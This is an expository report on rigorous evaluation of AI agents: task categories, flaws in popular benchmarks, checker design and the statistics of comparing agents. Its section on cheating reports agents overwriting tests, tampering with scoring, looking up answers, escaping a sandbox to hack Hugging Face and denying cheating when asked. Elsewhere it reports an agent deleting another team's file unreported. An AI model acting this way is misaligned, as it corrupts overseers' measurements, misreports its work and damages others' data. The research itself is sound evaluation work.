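Goodwin sorted yes/no tasks by which agents could succeed at them. A task is inconsistent if at least one initial state has no desired history starting from it. His example is a task that requires an agent to be in two places at once. Another example is the thermostat that must keep a room above 20 degrees when the room starts at 15. No agent can succeed at such a task, because success requires passing from every initial state. To check for this, a task author can run a reference solution from each initial state and see whether it passes the checker. If it doesn't, either the task or the solution is faulty, and the author can't conclude anything from an agent's failure until they know which.

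A task is achievable if a single agent can do it from every initial state. Goodwin imagines a search for a crashed aeroplane's flight recorder in which the only possible agents are walking robots, which can recover it on land, and submarines, which can recover it at sea. The task is consistent because there is always some way to do it, but it is not achievable because no single agent can do it in both cases. Achievability can be checked in the same way as capability, by running the reference solution with the agents' own tools and permissions.

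A task is independent of the agent if

for every w in I: either every possible agent passes from w, or none does

A task is independent if the agent's actions don't affect the outcome. Goodwin's example is getting a particular star to explode at a particular time. An achievable independent task is inevitable, like getting the sun to rise tomorrow. If every agent passes a task, it may be inevitable or merely easy. The task's author can find out by running an agent that deliberately does the job wrong. That agent should fail if the task is merely easy.

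An agent can achieve some tasks by doing nothing, but would fail them if it did the wrong thing. If it is raining, an agent told to water the lawn can stand still, but it will fail if it holds a large umbrella over the grass. Goodwin calls these default tasks, and defines doing nothing as sending only a designated "null" command. Evaluators can check for such tasks by running an agent that stops immediately and seeing whether it passes.

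Three trial runs therefore cover most of the categories. In this table, passing means passing from every initial state:

| Kind of task | Reference solution | Agent that does nothing | Agent that does the job wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the right actions | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Achieved by doing nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Inevitable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Inconsistent or unachievable | Fails | Fails | Fails |

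The runs can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because Goodwin's definitions cover all possible agents and an author can try only a few. A task's category also depends on the set of possible agents. Goodwin notes that bringing back rocks from the moon is achievable only if that set includes rockets.

### Flaws in ten benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two conditions that a benchmark's results must meet. Task validity means an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the checker's verdict correctly shows whether the agent did the task. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmarks report their results, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity,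 seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The checker passes these attempts if the database is unchanged. An agent that returns nothing passes all of them without looking up the ticket or reading the airline's rules. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Requiring an agent to pass the same task several times in a row doesn't fix this, because an agent that returns nothing passes these tasks every time.

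These are default tasks in Goodwin's sense, since the null command succeeds and an agent that changes the ticket fails. Refusing is correct, but the database ends up the same whether the agent makes an informed refusal or does nothing at all. Goodwin's umbrella task suggests two repairs. The task designer can require a visible sign of the decision, such as a message giving the reason for the refusal. Or the designer can include initial states with a refundable ticket as well as a non-refundable one, and keep the customer's request the same. An agent that always does nothing, or always makes the change, will then fail one of the two cases.

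The case also shows that the two kinds of validity overlap. Zhu, Jin and colleagues use it to illustrate a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list it under outcome validity. Both descriptions fit, because the set of desired histories includes one it shouldn't, and with only one initial state, the task's author can't catch agents that exploit this.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had a more serious flaw. Its tests were in a password-protected ZIP archive on a disk that the agent could write to. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing the archive's contents or overwriting them. An agent could replace every test with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. A do-nothing agent wouldn't have revealed this flaw, because exploiting it requires overwriting the tests.

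The tasks in KernelBench are to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its checker compared each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs, but varied only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. For some tasks, even varying the numbers did little to expose wrong programs. One function, for example, subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with 0. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so a program that ignores its input passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked them by hand and ran them on an existing collection of generated programs. They found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

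Checkers that use a language model as a judge can make simpler mistakes. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge accepted this answer.

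Errors can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and its checkers looked for particular elements on live web pages. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section broke, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. A reference solution that passed when the tasks were new might have failed a year later.

Few of the ten benchmarks had been through the trial runs described above. According to the detailed assessments, six had an automatic reference solution, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported results for something like a trivial agent, a search engine.

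Unexpectedly good results can also reveal a fault in a test. While improving CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents attack websites, Zhu, Jin and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of task. The agents had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could also contact the server directly, and the checker didn't distinguish between the two. Blocking the direct route lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

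These findings apply to the benchmark versions that existed at the time, and maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws since. The benchmarks were also chosen for their popularity, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for agent benchmarks in general.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Careful review before release doesn't prevent such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and deliberate attempts to exploit its tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still reports defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In 16 of them, the instruction and the checker disagreed. Twelve had broken or become unreliable because something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 8, the environment was faulty, often because it allowed too little memory or time for a correct solution. Some tasks had more than one defect.

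Buchanan and colleagues released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, mostly upwards. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On one of these, which asks for a single program that works in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Agents had often solved these five tasks, but the old checkers had rejected their work.

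Other repairs removed credit that agents hadn't earned. On a typesetting task, a broken environment had left the checker with no correct answer to compare against, and the checker had passed outputs that the repaired version rejects. After the repair, the task's pass rate fell from 53% to 37%. Across the 28 tasks, 17 pass rates rose, 10 fell and one stayed the same, although many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

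The ranking of the agents hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved by more than three places. Anyone who used version 2.0 to choose a strong agent over a weak one could therefore keep that choice.

The defects still matter despite this stability, because the scores can be wrong even when the ranking is stable. If a company wants to know what share of such work it can hand over to an agent, an error of 12 points matters, even if every rival's score is wrong by the same amount. The correlation also covers agents of very different ability, from under 40% upwards, and large gaps between them are hard to reverse. The order of agents with similar scores is less secure, and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, for example, climbed three places. The two versions also share 61 tasks that needed no repair,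 so a high correlation was likely from the start.

The defects affected some agents more than others. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks gained little from the repairs. The two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1. The old version had therefore understated the difference between strong and weak agents. Defects can also put one harness at a disadvantage. In an earlier repair of the same benchmark, the Chinese developer Z.ai found that a missing software package had made Claude Code crash. According to Z.ai, repairs to the environments alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 52.4% to 57.9%.

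When a task's instructions don't match its tests, a maintainer can change either one. Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling an agent what the tests check can give away part of the solution. Changing the tests this way keeps the task's original difficulty, but the maintainer has to know which solutions are correct.

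Tasks can break after release, so an author also has to repeat the checks. Buchanan and colleagues rebuild each environment and rerun its reference solution, which detects changes that stop the solution from working. They also have AI agents look for other defects. These agents found 20 of the 28 tasks that needed repair (71.4%), and 20 of the 35 tasks they flagged needed repair (57.1%). These figures somewhat overstate the agents' accuracy, because their findings were used to help decide which tasks to repair.

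In a second trial, on 34 tasks from another collection, the AI agents flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of them. The agents missed a task whose reference answer was wrong. Rerunning the reference solution can't detect this kind of mistake, because the checker still accepts the wrong answer.

### Judging the end state or the whole history

A checker that matches the instruction may still examine too little of the history. Judging only the end state has the advantage of letting agents reach the goal in ways the task author didn't think of. Liang and colleagues use this approach for their calendar and email tasks, where an agent has to make the requested changes and preserve relevant existing data.

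Many checkers don't test whether the agent also changed something it shouldn't have. According to Zhu, Jin and colleagues, τ-bench compares the entire database with the correct one, while OSWorld and WebArena inspect only the parts that the task concerns. An OSWorld agent could change the right setting, also delete the user's photographs, and still pass.

Agents do cause damage of this kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the checker had measured only free disk space, the run would have passed.

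Evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use is weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents from public websites, and a language model classified 622 of its 3,607 reports (17.2%) as destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a task that went normally. The collection therefore doesn't show what share of attempts cause such damage.

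A checker can protect the user's data by comparing everything before and after an attempt and failing any attempt that changed more than it should. But this check can be too strict if it enforces a rule the instruction doesn't state. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about speeding up a database query, the checker required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't mention this. Buchanan and colleagues counted the omission as a defect and added the requirement to the instruction.

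Whether a checker should fail an agent for changing something it wasn't asked to change depends on what a competent person would take for granted. Such a person knows not to delete a colleague's files, but it's less clear whether a program may reorganise a database file. Instructions can settle the doubtful cases, though they can't list everything that an agent shouldn't break. The task author can also run several different correct solutions and see what they change. If one of them rewrites a log or leaves a temporary file, the checker should allow it.

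Even comparing the complete end state can miss damage, such as when an agent buys a duplicate train ticket and then cancels it. If an agent takes a website offline for an hour and then restores it, only a log of events shows the harm.

The history can also help explain a failure. Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong calendar entry may come from a mistake about time zones, a conflict between appointments, or messages that contradict each other. The final calendar looks the same in each case. This is a reason to keep the history, but not to penalize agents that get the right result by an unusual route.

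How an agent got its answer matters if it shows that the agent didn't do the task. An agent that solves a security puzzle and one that finds the answer on a website can submit identical text, and a checker that receives only the answer will score them the same.

### Cheating on the evaluation

In the formal frameworks, an agent can't interfere with its own evaluation. Goodwin makes the evaluation part of the task, and his specification requires the task to stay the same after every step. An agent's commands can change only the outside world and its own memory. In practice, the evaluation is a program, and the agent may be able to find, read or rewrite it.

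*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Training with rewards can encourage this behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully so that models don't learn unintended ways to earn a high reward. In a prominent example from July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for information that would help them in a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in August.

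One response is to move the evaluation out of the agent's reach. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. In a pilot study, the agents worked in the original research code and reported their own results, and they cheated severely on 5 of the 12 tasks. Some reported results for only the easier part of the test data, and others used the test data to choose their model, changed the scoring program, or wrote the final outputs directly into their code.

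For the main study, Zhong and colleagues hid the test data from the working agent. A second agent ran the submitted model on that data, and a third audited the record of the attempt for cheating. It found none in any run on the 25 tasks. The auditing agents had recognised every known case of cheating from the pilot, so they probably didn't overlook similar behaviour. However, the researchers had also repaired the code and clarified the measures, so separating the work from the testing may not fully explain the improvement.

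*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring functions. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The changes did not lower success on the tasks.

Protecting the checker doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting a secret text called a flag. Each model attempted each task under three different prompts, and the study audited the records of all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Agents had searched the internet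 for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation software's files. Without these passes, the average was 26.1%.

Some of this depends on what counts as cheating. Only the other two prompts explicitly banned searching for solutions, and a security expert at work may look up whatever they like. An agent that searches the web without a ban has arguably followed the instruction but not the author's intention. The same gap between instruction and evaluation caused most of Terminal-Bench's defects. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

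The 26.1% figure also doesn't measure what the models could do, because an agent that looked up a solution might have solved the task itself if it had no internet access. Counting its pass as a failure is right if the question is whether it did the task as intended. To find out whether it could have done so, an evaluator has to run the attempt again with internet access blocked.

Somebody has to examine the history to detect cheating, but there are usually too many records for people to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods on programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only a little. Efroni considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable, and instead builds tasks with planted shortcuts that leave a detectable sign when an agent uses them.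 This reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts but misses any shortcuts that agents discover themselves.

Asking the agent is not a reliable way to check whether it did the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on security tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

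Attempts also have to be kept separate from one another. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If one attempt leaves files that later attempts can read, a single cheat could therefore affect many results.

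Cheating is a particular problem for comparisons because agents cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Among the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate that Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

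These rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the opportunities to cheat differ. They may also rise as tasks get harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

The differences are nevertheless large enough to change a ranking. Suppose two agents each pass 40 of 100 tasks, but one cheated on 2 of its passes and the other on 20. Without those passes, their totals are 38 and 20. In Kouremetis's study, cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. The high rank correlation between the two versions of Terminal-Bench does not rule out this problem, because both versions count a pass in the same way, however the agent obtained it.

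## Giving agents the same starting states and chance events

Even with a sound checker and honest agents, one agent can beat another by luck. In Tileworld, where agents push tiles into holes that appear at random, an agent will probably score higher if more holes appear near it. Evaluators can give both agents the same starting states and chance events, run enough attempts for luck to average out, or combine the two.

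### Writing chance into the starting state

Goodwin treats all future chance events as a hidden part of the starting state. He pictures this part as a list that an oracle wrote at the beginning of time. In Tileworld, the list would give when and where every hole appears. Two agents that start from the same complete state then face the same holes, so any difference in their scores comes from the agents.

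The single probability distribution used to calculate an expected score therefore also covers where the holes will appear. The list can also include errors in an agent's sensors, so that two thermostats get the same faulty reading at noon. Goodwin treats any other agents as part of the environment, so their choices are also chance events. This is harder to imagine, because another person's choices depend on what the agent does. The oracle would have to write down how a customer would respond to everything the agent might say.

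Nobody can write down the real future, but in a simulation the random numbers can serve as the list. Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, used this idea to search for good policies. They assume a simulator that doesn't generate its own random numbers and has to be given one at each step:

next state = g(s, a, p)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and p is a random number between 0 and 1. If an action should lead to state X with probability 1/3 and to state Y otherwise, g returns X when p is at most 1/3 and Y when p is larger. The complete state is (s, p₁, p₂, p₃, ...), and each step uses up one number. An observer who sees only s can't tell this simulation from an ordinary one, because every outcome has the same probability as before.

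To compare policies, Ng and Jordan draw a limited number of scenarios, each made up of a starting state and the random numbers that determine later chance events, and run every policy on all of them. In one experiment, a policy had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away while random disturbances shifted the rider's balance. They searched for a policy ten times, using 30 scenarios each time. The resulting policies had median riding distances of 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, while earlier researchers had reported rides of about 7 kilometres. (A ride can be slightly shorter than a kilometre because the goal has a radius of 10 metres.) The methods also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reusing the random numbers.

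### Keeping the same luck with the same event

Researchers who simulate epidemics or economies call this technique common random numbers. To find out how many infections a vaccine prevents, they run a simulated epidemic with and without the vaccine, using the same random numbers both times.

A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, called the seed. Using the same seed twice gives the same sequence, but the same event can still get a different number in each run, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. Many simulations take all their numbers from one sequence, in order. If the vaccine prevents one infection, the program no longer draws a number for that person's recovery time, so the next event gets that number instead. From then on, chance events in the two epidemics are unrelated.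 To fix this, the program can calculate each random number from a label for the event, so that a given person's recovery time uses the same number in both runs.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) kept the random numbers aligned in three health simulations in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. With this alignment, some applications needed less than a tenth as many runs to reach the same precision.

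Agents in a simulated environment cause the same misalignment by taking different actions. If Tileworld draws a random number whenever an agent bumps into an obstacle, a clumsy agent will face different holes from a careful one, even with the same seed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with this when replaying old agents' recorded actions in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. In one condition, it resets the random number generator to the same seed before every interaction, so that one interaction can't change the random numbers in the next. But every interaction then starts with the same random number, so a simulated service that is supposed to fail occasionally might fail every time or never.

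Some benchmarks include the seed in the task. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), which tests agents on large sets of tools, the seed determines details such as which users exist and what permissions they have, while the rules of the environment stay the same. An evaluator can therefore test every agent on the same list of seeds. The list should be long, since a single seed shows only how the agents do under one set of random conditions.

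### Two doors

To give agents the same chance events, we must decide how those events are linked, and this decision can change which agent dominates. Suppose each of two doors hides a prize half the time, worth €10 behind the left door and €11 behind the right. An agent may open only one door. One agent always opens the left door, and the other always opens the right.

The description doesn't specify whether the prizes are linked. Perhaps there is either a prize behind both doors or no prize at all, or perhaps each door has its own coin toss:

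| Hidden state | Left agent | Right agent | Probability if linked | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes behind both doors | €10 | €11 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Prize behind the left door only | €10 | €0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Prize behind the right door only | €0 | €11 | 0 | 1/4 |
| No prizes | €0 | €0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the prizes are linked, only two hidden states are possible, and the right agent dominates the left agent because it does at least as well in both. If the prizes are independent, the left agent wins €10 in a state where the right agent gets nothing, so neither dominates.

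The link makes no difference to either agent alone. The left agent wins €10 half the time in both versions, and no number of attempts by either agent could show which version is true, because each attempt reveals only one door's prize. If somebody placed the prizes beforehand, a person could discover the link by opening both doors. But if a computer draws the prize after the agent has chosen, there is only one draw per attempt, and what the other door would have held depends entirely on how the author models chance. A claim that one agent dominates another in such an environment is therefore incomplete unless it states how the chance events are linked.

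Expected scores avoid this problem. In both versions, the left agent's expected score is €5 and the right agent's is €5.50, because each depends only on how often that agent's own door has a prize.

The link does affect how many attempts it takes to detect the 50-cent difference. With linked prizes, the right agent wins either €1 more or the same amount, so the difference has a standard deviation of €0.50. With independent prizes, the difference ranges from €10 less to €11 more, and its standard deviation is about €7.43. Measuring the average difference with a standard error of 10 cents would take 25 pairs of attempts with linked prizes and about 5,500 with independent ones. An author who cares only about expected scores can choose the link that makes the comparison most precise.

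A bad choice of how random numbers determine results can mislead someone who picks the best of many policies. Ng and Jordan construct a case with infinitely many actions, each of which earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every action is worth 0 on average. They link the random numbers to the actions in such a complicated way that, for any finite set of scenarios, some action earns 1 in all of them. The search would choose this action and estimate its value as 1. The problem disappears if the same random number gives every action the same result.

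### Subtracting scores task by task

Agents that do the same tasks share something even if they don't share chance events, because some tasks are harder than others for everyone. An evaluator can use this by subtracting the two agents' scores on each task and averaging the differences. For n tasks, the variance of the average difference is

Var(average of A − average of B) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

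Var(A) measures how much agent A's score varies from task to task. Cov(A, B), the covariance, is positive if the agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks. An unpaired comparison uses only each agent's overall score, so it cannot account for the covariance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison wherever practical because it gives a more precise answer without more attempts.

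Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each passes about 60%. Each variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the covariance is 0.12. The standard errors are then

unpaired: √(0.48 / 100) = 6.9 percentage points

paired: √(0.24 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points

An unpaired comparison would need 200 tasks to be as precise. Pairing improves precision because only tasks on which the agents get different results affect the difference between their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the agents differ on about 24 tasks, compared with about 48 if their results were unrelated.

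A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's scores. For two models with similar scores, this happens when the correlation between their scores is about 0.5.

Now suppose that agent A passes 17 tasks that B fails, and B passes 7 that A fails, so A is 10 points ahead. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, which is 13.6 points without pairing and 9.6 with it, so only the paired comparison suggests a real difference. But these margins assume that the average follows a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this assumption for fewer than a few hundred tasks. An exact alternative, the sign test, treats the 24 tasks where the agents differ as coin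 tosses. Fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 7 about 6.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so A's lead is borderline.

Sharing chance events as well as tasks usually increases the covariance, but it can reduce it. If exactly one of the two doors always had a prize behind it, one agent's good luck would be the other's bad luck. The standard deviation of the difference would rise to €10.50, so it would be better to draw chance events separately for each agent.

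### Chance inside the agent

Developers can rarely give AI agents all the same chance events, partly because some of the randomness comes from the agent itself. Goodwin's controller involves no chance, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler chooses one at random. Goodwin's framework could cover such an agent only if the oracle's list included the sampler's random numbers.

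In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had several models use the same random numbers to choose tokens. If two models assign the same probabilities to the next token, they choose the same token. Each model still gives every answer with the same probability, and only the pairing of answers between models changes. On computer science questions, comparing two small Llama models to a given precision took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed version of it. There was almost no reduction for very different models, because sharing random numbers didn't make their results more alike.

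The shared numbers also changed some rankings. Many leaderboards rank models by win rate, which is how often people or a judge prefer a model's answer to a rival's. Unlike expected scores, win rates depend on the link between chance events. With two doors, the left agent beats the right agent a quarter of the time if the prizes are independent, but never if they are linked. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two questions, where each model has these chances of giving the preferred answer:

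| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate luck | Win rate, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

In this example, Model 1 ranks last when the models use separate random draws and first when they use the same ones. The ranking with shared draws matches the ranking by each model's average chance of giving a preferred answer. In a test with 500 real questions, a Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first with separate draws, but the original alone came first with shared draws.

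The method requires the models to divide text into the same tokens, and the evaluator has to control their samplers. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet seldom allow that control. Some accept a seed, but the results can still vary, partly because of how their hardware handles many requests at once. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, a 2026 study of security tests, rerunning four agents with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts, compared with 6.7% to 15.1% for a new seed. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending a model the same request 50 times, asking for a program that reproduces a simple environment. The first three replies were all different programs, and 18 of the 50 were completely correct.

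### Live and frozen environments

The environment is easier to control if it runs on the evaluator's own computers. Starting a fresh container for each attempt, as Terminal-Bench does, gives every agent the same files and programs. But this restores only the starting state. Ng and Jordan point out that even if researchers can return a physical system to any state, they can't reuse the same chance events. For example, a researcher can put a robot's blocks back in place but can't make one slip exactly the same way again.

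Websites and online services are harder to control. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists external services, the model's sampling and the scoring as sources of randomness in agent tests. A search engine may return different pages an hour later, and a flight may sell out between two attempts. The agents can also affect each other, for example when one books the last seat and makes the other's task impossible. Over months, changes to websites can break tasks, as happened to OSWorld's tasks on live web pages.

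Researchers can freeze a web environment by saving a copy of the pages or running a private version of the service. Every agent then sees the same prices and search results, and another researcher can repeat the comparison a year later. However, a saved page can respond only to actions that somebody anticipated. A frozen environment also can't show how an agent handles a website that has just changed its layout, which a buyer may want to know.

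Scripted changes can preserve some of this realism. VibeLifeBench's timeline delays the same flight on the same simulated day for every agent, so the environment changes but no agent gets luckier conditions than another.

If the test has to use live websites, the evaluator can run both agents on each task at about the same time and alternate which one starts. A change in a website will then usually affect both. This doesn't work if both agents try to book the same seat. It also doesn't work for comparing a new result with an old published score, because the difference in scores may also reflect whatever has changed since.

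A checker can add its own variation to the results. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model as a judge, ran its whole test three times for each of two models, with a fresh environment and simulated user each time. The models' success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. When the judge graded the same recorded attempts three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the judge's variation is clearly not negligible. A researcher can reduce it without rerunning the agent by grading each recorded attempt several times.

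### How much scores vary between runs

When evaluators can't give agents the same chance events, they have to repeat the attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores from single runs vary. They tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two sampler settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

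The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested two versions of an agent once each could therefore see an improvement of two or three points when there was none.

One of the sampler settings was a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the sampler's choices are. At zero, the sampler should always choose the most probable token, so every run should be identical. The scores still varied, and their standard deviation was no smaller than at the normal temperature in any of the six pairings of model and harness. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can change which token is most probable.

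A single changed token can change the result. In one task, an agent had to add a function to Django, a software package for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded. With the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 at normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

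Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can turn random variation within tasks into fixed differences between them, which repeated attempts can't average out. Suppose a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, it always gets the questions where that chance is above 50% right and the others wrong. The results no longer vary between attempts, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

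Repetition is more reliable but takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, per agent. These figures come from three models and one benchmark, so other agents may need more or fewer runs.

Repeating the runs also can't remove the luck in the choice of tasks. After enough runs, an evaluator knows which agent does better on these 500 tasks, but the other agent might do better on another 500. In Miller's example, where the tasks' difficulties are spread evenly, four attempts per task halve the variance of the average score compared with one attempt, but unlimited attempts reduce it by only two thirds.

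Pairing reduces the random variation that remains after repeated attempts. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models have to be about 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem to detect the difference. Pairing or repetition alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing requires the result of every task, so others can't make this more precise comparison when developers publish only an overall score.

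### Succeeding every time

An average over repeated attempts doesn't show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated on a few. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Another agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks.

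Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. They are limited versions of the pessimistic and optimistic definitions of success described earlier. To estimate pass^k from m attempts of which c succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failures:

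pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, half of the possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate for five attempts is 0.5. The benchmark's result is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but 15.5% all five times. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of them all five times. It therefore solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes.

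The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If a program can check each result and try again, as with a mathematical proof, the chance of at least one success matters most. If an agent issues refunds to customers without supervision, its owner needs it to be right every time. An average works when all failures are about equally serious and users can tolerate some of them.

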